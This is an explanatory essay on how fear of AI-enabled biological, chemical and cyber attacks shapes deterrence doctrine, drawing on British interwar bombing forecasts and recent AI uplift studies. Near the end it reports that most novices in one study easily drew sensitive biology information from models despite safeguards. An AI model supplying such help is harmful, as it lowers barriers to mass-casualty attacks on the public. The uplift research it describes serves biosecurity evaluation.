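# How fear of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks changes national security doctrine

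## What military doctrine is and how deterrence works

A national security doctrine is the settled principles by which a state says it will use, threaten or withhold force, and by which it trains and equips its forces. Governments usually revise these principles slowly, but several times since the First World War they have revised them quickly because they feared a new way of killing many people or crippling a country. Those fears have included poison gas, long-range bombers, germ weapons, terrorists with a nuclear or chemical device, and attacks through computer networks. The latest fear is that an AI model might guide a small group through making a pathogen or nerve agent, which used to require trained specialists, or let a few people carry out the kind of attack on a power grid that used to require a state's hackers.

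Most of the ways governments can respond to the threat of AI-enabled attacks predate AI. A state can give up a weapon and hope that others follow, threaten nuclear retaliation, strike first, prepare to withstand an attack, harass attackers in their own networks, or restrict access to the technology. Governments choose nearly all of these either to deter an opponent, meaning to persuade it not to attack, or because they suspect deterrence will fail.

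### Doctrine, strategy, declaratory policy and posture

Soldiers use the word "doctrine" more narrowly, for published guidance on how to fight. The American armed forces keep a library of this guidance, including a foundational volume, *Joint Warfighting*, from August 2023. A notice on *Joint Doctrine Home*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's public page for the library, describes joint doctrine since January 2019 as "official advice" and makes the commander's judgment paramount in all situations. Commanders therefore have discretion even under written doctrine, and the heads of government who decide on nuclear retaliation or preventive war have more.

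Strategy is a plan for achieving particular aims against particular opponents with the means available, and it changes when those opponents change. Doctrine is more general and often outlasts several strategies. Declaratory policy is a government's public statements about when it would use a weapon, especially nuclear weapons. Posture consists of the state's forces and where they are stationed, the money it spends on them, and the legal authorities under which its officials can act.

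Declaratory policy and posture can conflict. In 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised that his country would not use nuclear weapons first. But exercise papers that came out of East German archives after 1990 showed Warsaw Pact forces rehearsing early nuclear strikes.

### Weapons of mass destruction

The US Defense Department reserves the term "weapon of mass destruction" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that can cause mass casualties or destruction on a similar scale. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) A United Nations commission adopted much the same list in 1948 and added any future weapon of comparable effect. American criminal law defines the term much more broadly and includes ordinary bombs and grenades. In 2013 federal prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of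 mass destruction, which was a pressure cooker full of explosive.

Nuclear weapons clearly fit the military definition, and a contagious pathogen could in principle match them. Chemical weapons fit the definition poorly because the agent has to reach each victim in sufficient concentration, wind and rain disperse it, and a good mask stops much of it. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about 1% of the military dead.

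Cyber attacks fit the label even less well. Shutting down a power grid or hospital network kills people only indirectly, if at all, through cold, missed treatment or dirty water, and the toll depends on how fast engineers restore service. Governments group the most severe cyber attacks with biological and chemical weapons because such attacks could disable a country. "Mass-casualty capability", the means to kill or disable very many people in one attack or campaign, is a less misleading label for the whole group.

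Political decisions have widened the older label further. On 15 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order designating illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. He reasoned in the Federal Register's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) that the drug is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" because two milligrams can kill. The designation also covers the drug's core precursors, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration said that day in the DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025).

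Lethality per milligram is a poor test of whether fentanyl is a weapon of mass destruction, however, because overdoses kill people one at a time, over years, and in most cases nobody intended to kill them. The order also tells the defence secretary and the attorney general to determine whether the threat from fentanyl justifies further measures. Human Rights Watch, in *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025), warned that the order could enable militarised policing and abusive military action. The label can therefore affect what armed forces do, even when it is applied to something that is not a weapon of mass destruction.

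### Punishment, denial and restraint

The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the standard distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial (Nuclear Policy 101 lecture notes, 2025). Deterrence by punishment, which US documents also call cost imposition, threatens the attacker with unacceptable harm after an attack, for example from a bomber fleet. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack will not achieve its aim without intolerable losses, for example because the defender has a vaccine stockpile or a well-defended network.

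American planners add a third way to deter, encouraging restraint, which means convincing the opponent that holding back will lead to an outcome he can accept. The fullest statement of this idea is in the *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), which U.S. Strategic Command, the command responsible for American nuclear forces, wrote to guide planning through 2025. Its worked example is the 1991 effort to keep Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons against the coalition that was about to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

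Hussein had reasons to use chemical weapons. Gas had helped Iraq hold off Iran in the 1980s, and it might slow the coalition's advance, raise its casualties or frighten a member into leaving. The United States tried to deter him in all three ways at once. It deployed defences against Iraq's Scud missiles, which lowered the likely gain from a chemical attack. President George H. W. Bush sent a letter warning that the American people would "demand the strongest possible response", which many observers read as a nuclear threat. Washington also made clear that it wanted only to free Kuwait, so Hussein could expect to keep his regime if he did not use his chemical weapons.

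Iraq did not use them. The episode illustrates the three ways well, but it is weak evidence for any one of them, because all three were operating at once and Strategic Command had to infer what Hussein was thinking.

In 2022, US deterrence policy still rested on the account of how an opponent decides that Strategic Command had used in 2006. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, described his policy of "integrated deterrence" as reducing competitors' view of "the net benefits of aggression relative to restraint" (quoted in a study by NSI, 2023, a research company working for the US military). He also wanted the armed forces to work closely with allies and with the non-military arms of government, as Strategic Command had already asked.

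Deterrence works only if four conditions hold, which American defence analysts list as capability, communication, comprehension and credibility. The defender must have the means to do what it threatens or promises. Its message must reach the adversary's decision-makers, and they must understand it as intended and believe that the defender would act on it.

Credibility is the hardest part of deterrence. Military superiority does not guarantee it, because an opponent fighting for the survival of his regime may judge that the United States, with less at stake, will not accept the losses that acting would bring. Strategic Command calls this an asymmetry of stakes, and notes that it can also lead to "self-deterrence", where Washington reaches the same judgment about itself. One remedy is to invest in missile defences and preparations for treating casualties, which reduce the harm a war would do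 to the defender and so make its threat to fight more believable. Spending on denial can therefore strengthen a threat of punishment, although the two are separate ideas.

*Measuring Strategic Deterrence* (Ducharme, 2016) describes how a challenger with more resolve than the defender can also avoid testing a threat directly by taking what he wants in steps, each too small to be worth a fight. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this method to a child who, told not to go in the water, first dips his feet and then starts to wade. Threats of massive retaliation work much better against a single unmistakable attack than against a long series of small ones, which is one reason cyber attacks have troubled deterrence theorists.

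### The attacker's calculation

Strategic Command's planners treat every benefit and cost as having a value to the adversary and a probability in the adversary's mind. In its simplest form that reasoning fits on one line. An attack pays if

*pB* > *C* + *qP*

The left side is what the attacker can expect to gain and the right side is what he can expect to lose.

| Symbol | Meaning | What acts on it |
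|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the attack succeeds | Biodefence and hardened networks lower it; so do controls on AI models and dangerous materials |
| *B* | Benefit to the attacker if it succeeds | Quick treatment and recovery shrink it |
| *C* | Cost of trying, in money, time, skill and danger to the attacker | Controls on technology raise it; so does persistent engagement, the US practice of constant operations against adversaries' networks |
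| *q* | Chance that the defender identifies the attacker and punishes him | Better attribution raises it; so does a more believable threat |
| *P* | Loss that the punishment would inflict | Nuclear and conventional threats raise it |

Suppose an attacker values success at 100 and gives himself a 30 per cent chance of it. He counts the effort of trying as a loss of 5 and punishment as a loss of 200, and he puts the chance of punishment at 10 per cent. He expects to gain 30 and lose 25, so he attacks. The defender can deter him by cutting his chance of success to 20 per cent, raising the chance of punishment to 15 per cent, or increasing the loss from punishment to 300. Now suppose the original attacker gets a tool that doubles his chance of success and cuts the loss from trying to 1. His expected gain rises to 60, and if punishment is still a loss of 200, the defender needs almost a 30 per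 cent chance of punishment to deter him, up from 12.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what governments fear from AI. A technology that makes attacks easier and more likely to succeed can mean that the same threat of punishment no longer deters them.

*q* is the product of two probabilities, the chance that the defender identifies the attacker and the chance that it acts once it has. If the first is 50 per cent and the second is 40 per cent, *q* is 20 per cent. If an attacker is certain of staying anonymous, *q* is zero for him, and the size of the punishment makes no difference to him.

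The line also assumes that holding back has a value of zero, but the attacker may expect holding back to turn out very badly. Strategic Command uses Japan in 1941 as its example. Many senior Japanese officers expected to lose a long war with the United States, yet Japan's leaders thought the embargo on raw materials, and the loss of standing it brought, worse than such a war. If *R* is the value of holding back, the full condition for attack is *pB* − *C* − *qP* > *R*, and when *R* is far enough below zero, a state will attack even if it expects to lose more than it gains. A state can raise a rival's *R* by promising limited war aims, or by renouncing a weapon if that convinces the rival that it can safely go without one too.

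Preemption and preventive war differ from deterrence. A state that bombs a weapons plant is trying to take away the other side's choice rather than influence it.

Every quantity in the formula is the attacker's own estimate, which may be wrong. Before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Husband Kimmel grouped his ships together to protect them from sabotage, which made an air attack look more promising to the Japanese. The attacker's temperament also matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 have the same expected loss, but a cautious leader will dread the rare catastrophe that a gambler would dismiss. This difference affects how well calculated ambiguity works, the policy of not saying whether a non-nuclear attack would bring a nuclear response. "Ambiguity does not deter universally", as the French strategist Thérèse Delpech put it in a line that Ducharme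 quotes. Uncertainty frightens cautious leaders, but a risk-taker may see it as an opportunity.

Nearly every term is hard to apply to terrorist groups. Strategic Command observes that outsiders often cannot tell who in such a group makes decisions or what those people value, and that there is no established channel for warning them. The groups own little that a defender can threaten to destroy, so *P* is small, and their attacks can be hard to trace, so *q* is small too. *P* is even smaller for a group already at war with the United States, because it counts only the extra punishment that an attack would bring. After 2001, al-Qaeda could reasonably assume that Washington was already doing everything in its power to destroy it. The threat of punishment may still deter other people whom the plot needs, such as financiers and suppliers, because they have more to lose. Against the core of the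 group, a defender has to rely mostly on denial.

Nobody can directly observe these values in a real opponent, and when deterrence succeeds, the only visible result is that an attack did not happen. There have also been few crises between nuclear powers to learn from, so the US Naval War College, where Ducharme taught, turned to wargames. Players there rate each side's willingness to escalate after every move. In one game, the adversary team rated American resolve higher when American forces seemed to be reassuring their allies. The correlation was moderate, and Ducharme declines to call it causal. Wargames can show how people reason under a threat, but they cannot show that a particular threat would have stopped a particular leader.

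### How to tell whether a doctrine has changed

Fear of a new weapon prompts many speeches and alarming threat assessments, but these are weak evidence of a new doctrine because governments can easily make them and then forget them. A change in declared policy, such as a new nuclear policy or a signed treaty, is stronger evidence because allies and opponents plan around it, and reversing it later damages the government's reputation. The strongest evidence is a change in forces, budgets or legal authority. Such changes take years, often need a legislature's consent, and alter what the state can do regardless of what its leaders say.

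The ranking is only a rule of thumb, because a country that already has nuclear weapons can extend its existing threats to cover a new kind of attack without buying anything. A secret programme can also change a country's military posture long before any official admits it.

Still, the ranking helps when the levels move in opposite directions, as they have in Washington. The administration that applied the term "weapon of mass destruction" to a street drug has also taken steps to shrink or abolish offices that deal with such weapons in the ordinary sense. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, lists among them the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate. In 2025 the Air Force closed its Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies to save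 money, although the centre's budget was small. The government's language suggests that its concern about these weapons grew, but its staffing and spending decisions suggest the opposite. Unless other agencies have taken over the work, those decisions are the better guide to how the government would cope with a chemical or biological attack.

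## How fear of a new weapon turns into doctrine

Governments often change doctrine because of a weapon that has not yet done what they fear. A demonstrated capability is one whose effects people have seen and measured, in war or in trials. When a capability is only perceived, officials have to estimate what an enemy could build, how much harm each attack would cause and how the victims would behave. They can seldom wait for a demonstration, because a fighter force or a vaccine stockpile takes years to build. So somebody puts a number on the danger, and other officials use it to plan hospitals, budgets and alliances, whether or not it is right.

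A vivid demonstration can have the same effect as a number. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a briefing for officials next door to the White House. According to TIME, the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration made the danger easy to picture, but it didn't show whether someone without Casagrande's training could assemble the ingredients.

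### Rival explanations

Political scientists disagree about how a perceived threat becomes doctrine. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* compares two explanations, using France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. In organisation theory, armed services seek autonomy, money and less uncertainty. They are therefore expected to favour attack, because the attacker chooses the time and place, to resist new methods, and to pay little attention to foreign policy. In balance-of-power theory, doctrine responds to the strength of rival states. When a rival becomes dangerous, civilian leaders are expected to stop leaving doctrine to the services and force changes on them. Posen finds more support for balance-of-power theory, and his best-known case of civilian intervention is Britain's turn to fighter defence in the late 1930s.

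Frank L. Smith III argues in *American Biodefense* that neither the level of threat nor bureaucratic interest explains why the American armed forces neglected defence against germ weapons for decades and let civilian agencies take the lead. He blames soldiers' ideas about war. Their training and research concern "kinetic" weapons, which work by impact and blast, and a weapon that works by infection does not fit those ideas. According to a review from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the book also describes how the military folded such threats into catch-all acronyms. *The Shaping of United States Biodefense Posture*, a dissertation that tests Smith's idea against rival theories, finds some support for each, but the most for a "chemical frame", in which officials thought of germs as a sort of gas and were slow to develop countermeasures as a result. On this view, a service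 will prepare for a new threat to the extent that it resembles an old one. Smith also asks whether the military will neglect cyber weapons in the same way. The constant cyber operations that the United States adopted in 2018 suggest that it has not.

Other scholars look at how people talk about danger. Threat inflation means presenting a threat as greater than the evidence supports, whether in good faith or because a budget depends on it. If it drives doctrine, estimates will tend to be too high, especially where the people making them stand to gain and nobody else can check. Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as an emergency because someone with authority successfully describes it as one. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* uses the term "securitising actor" for whoever presents the issue as a threat to something's existence, such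 as a government, and "referent object" for the thing said to be threatened, such as the nation. The threat may be entirely real. The theory predicts that extraordinary measures will follow when the audience accepts the description, even if the danger has not changed. *How COVID-19 is reshaping US national security policy* finds an early example at the start of the Cold War, when fear of a biological attack drew American public health into national security.

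The simplest explanation is that governments neglect a danger until something terrible shocks them into changing a great deal at once, as the US government did after the anthrax letters of 2001. If this is right, doctrine should change suddenly and follow events more closely than forecasts.

### Fifty casualties a ton

British fear of the bomber in the 1920s and 1930s is a good test of these explanations because officials wrote down their forecasts, which can be compared with what happened in the Second World War.

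German aeroplanes raided London eighteen times in 1917 and 1918. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) points out that the risk to most Londoners was very small. But the attacks had a greater effect because they were new and killed children at home. Crowds sheltered in the Underground, as many as 300,000 people on one occasion. In 1924 the government set up a committee on air raid precautions, which concluded that the effect of future raids on morale would far exceed the physical damage.

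The Air Staff, the senior officers who directed the Royal Air Force, used the same raids to forecast casualties. Sixteen night attacks on London had killed 270 people and injured 818. The Air Staff believed that the bombers had dropped 21 tons, which makes 52 casualties a ton, and rounded this to 50, a third of them dead. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, criticised the figure in *The Expected Consequences* (1950). Two raids accounted for over 40 per cent of the casualties. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 casualties, and a rush to a shelter had caused another 28. A later official history estimated the weight of the bombs at about 24.5 tons. Using that weight and excluding the casualties from the shells and the rush gives about 38 casualties a ton. For the whole country over the entire First World War, the ratio was only 16 casualties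 a ton.

Titmuss shows in *The Expected Attack* that the multiplier stayed at 50 or above for sixteen years while the expected weight of bombs kept growing. The heaviest raid on London in the First World War had dropped three tons. In 1922 Lord Balfour, the former prime minister, warned of 75 tons a day. The Air Staff estimated 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 in 1937, and thought that 3,500 tons might fall in the first twenty-four hours. The experts knew that these figures were speculative. But the Ministry of Health had no way to dispute them, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from.

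That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs planned for war, assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. That total corresponds to 600 tons of bombs a day at 50 casualties a ton. The Ministry of Health estimated from the forecasts that between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds would be needed. The Home Office considered mass burial in lime, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms.

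New evidence at first raised the casualty forecasts. Reports from the Spanish Civil War described raids on Barcelona in March 1938 in which 42 tons of bombs caused 3,000 casualties, so the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. By the middle of 1939 the Home Office had figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, and the average was 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not establish whether the other ministries that needed this lower figure ever saw it.

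Fear of panic rested on even less evidence. Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found little basis for it beyond instinct. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 regular troops to control the expected flight from the capital. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the bombing there had produced no marked increase in acute mental illness.

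| | Forecast before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Close to 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
| Killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,600 in the whole war |
| Injured | 1.2 million in sixty days | About 237,000 in the whole war |

The outcomes for bombs and casualty rates come from Titmuss's later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*. The toll comes from the Ministry of Home Security's count in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*. The civil registrars' count of 62,464 dead in Great Britain is higher, partly because it includes people who died later of their injuries and people killed in accidents such as crashes of Allied aircraft. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1945) gives 57,468 killed by the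 end of September 1944, which is consistent with both counts.

The planners deserve credit for some of the gap between predicted and actual casualty rates, because shelters and evacuation saved lives. Germany also did not begin mass raids on London until a year into the war. Titmuss nevertheless thought the gap too wide for technical reasons alone to explain. He blamed uncritical use of the 1917–18 figures, a lack of research on high explosive, and an exaggerated respect for German air power.

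The forecasters also failed to foresee that bombing would mostly displace people rather than kill them. It forced 35 people out of their homes for every civilian it killed, about 2.25 million people by June 1941. The scale surprised the authorities, who had prepared for mass death and hysteria and had given much less thought to housing.

### What the forecasts changed

Fear of bombing began to shape British air policy before Britain had a likely enemy. In 1922 France had about 300 bombers and 300 fighters in its striking force, against fewer than 40 comparable British aircraft. Hardly anyone expected France to attack, but Balfour argued that the mere possibility was dangerous because it left British diplomacy dependent on French goodwill. *Retrenchment and Air Defence* (1957), by Basil Collier, the official historian of home defence, finds little evidence for Balfour's claim that 75 tons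 of bombs a day would make London uninhabitable. The Cabinet still approved an expansion in 1922 and a larger one in 1923, to 394 bombers and 204 fighters. The higher share of bombers reflected the Air Staff's belief that attack was the best defence.

Organisational interest, with some threat inflation, seems to explain the new squadrons better than the balance of power does. The Air Ministry was a young department competing with the army and navy for a role. It supplied much of the evidence about the threat, and it gained the squadrons. The French aircraft were real, however, so a balance-of-power theorist can still say that ministers were responding to them.

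By 1934 Britain was worried about Germany, and a committee that included the three service chiefs proposed spending £71 million over five years. About half was for the army, partly so that Britain could help hold the Low Countries and use bases there to defend London. Ministers cut the total by a third and the army's share by about half, but ordered more aircraft than the committee had suggested. They knew that the public wanted reassurance about bombing, and they hoped that a large air force would deter Hitler. The plan relied on deterrence by punishment, but Collier observes in *Disarmament and Rearmament* that it provided so few reserves that the goods were "nearly all in the shop window". Britain would have had little to sustain the punishment once a war began.

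Air defence, which is deterrence by denial, developed more slowly. A 1923 plan called for a fighter zone about fifteen miles deep around London, with listening devices on the coast, observer posts, 264 guns and 672 searchlights. Its weakness was warning time, because bombers had doubled in speed after 1918 and fighters had to take off while the raiders were still over the sea. A concrete "acoustic mirror" 200 feet long was built in Kent to pick up the sound of engines, but it gave disappointing results. The Conservative leader Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", which was a fair account of the technology until radar changed it within a few years.

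The change in priorities came later still. In a 1937 interim report, Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for co-ordination of defence, argued that the air force's first job was to keep Germany from winning quickly. The Cabinet approved the report on 22 December (Minister for Co-ordination of Defence, 1938). The next expansion scheme, in the spring of 1938, still provided for 73 bomber squadrons and 38 fighter squadrons.

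During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when war over Czechoslovakia seemed close, the government deployed its home defences and discovered how little it had. According to Collier's *The Eve of the War*, five of the 29 fighter squadrons fit to mobilise had modern aircraft, and London had 142 of its planned 450 barrage balloons. That autumn ministers gave fighters priority, but the new scheme still aimed for 85 bomber squadrons and 50 fighter squadrons.

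Posen argues that civilians forced a reluctant air force to defend the country. The air power historian David Jordan disputes such accounts, arguing that air defence was a constant feature of British air power between the wars. The plans of the 1920s support Jordan's view, since officers designed much of the system long before Inskip took an interest. But it was ministers who finally put fighters first, after a shock, though no bombs had fallen on Britain.

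The public feared gas more than high explosive. Five of the eight handbooks that the Air Raid Precautions Department issued in 1935 and 1936 dealt with gas, and by September 1938 civilians had about 35 million gas masks. Planners that year assumed that gas might make up a quarter of the bomb tonnage, although they doubted that Germany would use it. One reason for the emphasis was that a chemical defence department had studied gas for years, while the government had refused to pay for research on high explosive bombs. Officials prepared most thoroughly for the threat they already understood, much as Smith would predict. Another reason was morale, because people could put on a mask themselves. Germany never dropped gas on Britain, but nobody knows how far the masks were responsible.

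In diplomacy, fear of the bomber at first encouraged disarmament. At the Geneva conference in the early 1930s, British delegates worked for a ban or strict limits on bombers, despite their Air Ministry's misgivings. The talks failed, largely because an aggressor could drop bombs from aircraft that no treaty defined as bombers, including civil aircraft. While the talks lasted, ministers delayed rearmament to avoid undermining them.

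Later, the fear encouraged concessions to Hitler. Winston Churchill wrote afterwards that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with him. Churchill was not a neutral witness, since he opposed the Munich settlement. He had also fed the fear by telling Parliament in 1934 that bombing would drive 3 or 4 million people out of London. Dread of bombing cannot be separated from the other reasons for giving way, such as the real weakness of the defences. But France and Britain lost the support of some thirty Czech divisions by conceding, and when war came a year later the German government had no plan for an immediate assault on London.

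### Possible and plausible

The British forecasters went wrong partly because they treated what might happen as what would happen. In August 2026, two American specialists accused Washington of much the same mistake. April Arnold has worked on arms control for fifteen years, and Al Mauroni has worked on military defence against chemical and biological weapons for forty. Their paper, *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026), argues that imagined attacks, most recently with AI-enabled bioweapons, crowd out existing threats. Russia, for instance, has been using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops.

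One account describes a cycle in how the US government has treated weapons of mass destruction. During the Cold War, technical advisers with experience of the weapons guided the discussion. After September 2001, people from other fields took it over with untested scenarios, and when the invasion of Iraq turned up no such weapons, officials lost interest in the subject. Each real attack since has therefore caught the government unprepared, and a commission has then explained why. Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on threat reduction in 2019, and yearly conferences that brought policy and technical staff together stopped after 2023. The government also stopped funding a University of Maryland database on non-state groups' use of these weapons. As a result, fewer experts remain to challenge frightening scenarios.

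Arnold and Mauroni concede that concerns about AI may be valid. They want officials to test the assumptions behind each scenario, consult records of real incidents and keep technical experts involved. They also suggest that AI companies pay for projects such as the Maryland database. These are sensible proposals, and they would have helped in the 1930s, when better data from Barcelona may never have reached the ministries that needed it. But the 50-a-ton rule also came from records of real incidents, and such records can mislead when the technology has changed. Arnold and Mauroni are less convincing when they say that threats from unconventional weapons have not become more complex or dangerous. That depends on how much AI helps an attacker, which we cannot learn from earlier attacks.

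Others argue that waiting for proof is too dangerous when a single failure could be catastrophic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, ran an exercise in which experts considered a fictional pandemic that terrorists had caused with the help of AI. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* reports that technical and counter-terrorism specialists judged the scenario plausible and worth near-term action to prevent. The full report (NTI, 2025) adds that a technology is very difficult to control once people have widely adopted it, so a government that waits for an attack may lose its best options. However, an exercise cannot measure how likely its scenario is, and the two sides disagree about whether such an attack is plausible.

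The two sides would need to agree on roughly how likely an attack is. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would do a trillion dollars of damage, and that a precaution costing a billion dollars a year would halve the chance of it. The precaution pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack is above one in 500. At one in 100 it returns five dollars for every dollar spent, and at one in 10,000 it returns five cents. Nobody has a record of such attacks long enough to tell these probabilities apart. Arnold and Mauroni are right that mere possibility is not enough, since a large enough imagined disaster would justify any expense, but the absence of past attacks does not show that the chance is below one in 500.

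Fear of bombing both helped and harmed Britain's defence. If the government had waited for bombs to fall on London before planning its defence, it would have had no fighter system in 1940, and the first version of that system was a response to a French attack that almost nobody expected. But the same fear also helped to leave the army short of resources and may have made Hitler's demands harder to refuse. A government that cannot determine how likely an attack is can still ask which precautions would be useful if the forecast was wrong. Observer posts and fighters, unlike a million burial forms, were useful against an attack much lighter than the Air Staff had predicted.

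## How far AI lowers the barriers to biological and chemical attack

Whether an AI-enabled attack is plausible depends partly on what has kept people from making such attacks without AI. An attacker must first want to kill on a large scale, which very few people do. He has to know what to make and how to make it. He also needs hands-on skill, which biologists call "tacit knowledge", because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that written instructions do not cover. He has to get materials and equipment without alerting anyone. If he can't do everything himself, he has to hold a group together in secret. Finally, he has to deliver the agent to its victims in a form that still works. A chatbot can clearly supply knowledge, and since 2023 researchers have been trying to measure how much it helps with the rest.

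### How the barriers have held

Governments have found biological weapons hard to make even with money, scientists and legal cover. Perhaps two dozen states at most have tried since the First World War, and most of their programmes stayed small. Iraq filled missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 war, but the warheads would probably have destroyed most of their contents on impact. The Soviet Union was the main exception. Its programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and kept growing after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In 1979 a leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

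Private groups have achieved much less. The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo is the most instructive case because it had nearly everything terrorists usually lack: about 10,000 followers in Japan, a great deal of money, land to build on, and university-trained scientists. From 1990 it tried to produce germ weapons, and several times it released what it had made in and around Tokyo. Investigators have never linked a death to those releases.

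The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. It killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when more than 5,000 others went to hospital. Even this was a small fraction of the casualties its leaders intended. They had built a plant to make sarin by the ton, but it never worked properly, and their chemists rushed the subway batch because the sect expected a police raid. The sarin was impure and the method of spreading it was crude. A month later, two Americans with far fewer resources used a truck bomb to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City.

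An AI model with a microbiologist's knowledge might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's biologists find their mistakes. It would have been less help in dealing with the sect's leaking chemical plant or the police.

Motive may be the strongest barrier and the least studied. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the risk researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and the few who do rarely have the biological training. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will close this gap by giving expertise to people who are malicious but otherwise average. AI could do this without increasing the number of people who want to carry out attacks.

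### Why removing one barrier can matter little or a great deal

Suppose someone has the motive, which leaves five barriers, and has a one-in-five chance of getting past each. Their chance of getting past all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If an AI model raises their chance at the knowledge barrier to 0.8, their overall chance rises to 0.00128, which is four times as high but still very small.

| Chance of passing each barrier | Chance of passing all five | Roughly |
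|---|---|---|
| 0.2 at all five | 0.00032 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 0.8 at one, 0.2 at four | 0.00128 | 1 in 780 |
| 0.4 at all five | 0.01024 | 1 in 98 |
| 0.9 at four, 0.2 at one | 0.131 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.9 at four, 0.8 at one | 0.525 | 1 in 2 |

A beginner gains more from modest help at every barrier than from a lot of help at one. But when a group has only one weakness and AI fixes it, the group's chance of success rises from about one in eight to better than even. This is why some researchers worry more about trained biologists with AI than about novices. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Some scientists dispute that conclusion, but a person in such a job would already have passed most of the barriers.

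The danger also grows with the number of people who try. If 100 people each have a 0.00032 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.032. If AI raises that chance to 0.00128 and convinces ten times as many people that an attack is worth trying, the expected number rises fortyfold to 1.28.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI uses the same arithmetic to argue for calm. Olvera writes that if an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, it succeeds less than 1% of the time, so help with a few steps leaves the odds extremely low. This assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step. With two tries, each step has a 75% chance of working and the attack succeeds about 13% of the time. An attacker can repeat a failed experiment, though he may not get a second chance after a supplier has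 called the police. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the steps as independent, but somebody competent at one is likely to be competent at the next. The model shows which quantities matter, but nobody knows their real values.

### Questions and plans on paper

Uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model than with other resources. Researchers measure it by giving some participants a model and others only the internet. The early trials found little uplift. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a chatbot, and OpenAI found at most a mild gain from GPT-4 among 100 participants. Those trials used models from 2023, and their results are now only of historical interest.

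Later models have helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who could program, each worked either with AI or without it on longer design and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices. Nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite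 the safeguards.

People can still be wrong most of the time after a fourfold gain. On one of the eight sets, a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, novices with AI scored 28% and leading experts 22%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). The latest models scored 55% to 61% without human involvement. So the novices failed to use much of the models' knowledge, though they may use more of it as people get used to working with AI.

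Writing a plan for an attack is a harder test than answering questions, because the writer has to make the parts fit together. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of the company's Claude model without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no such trial for the other six AI companies in its comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement from using Claude as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the step precautionary, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons.

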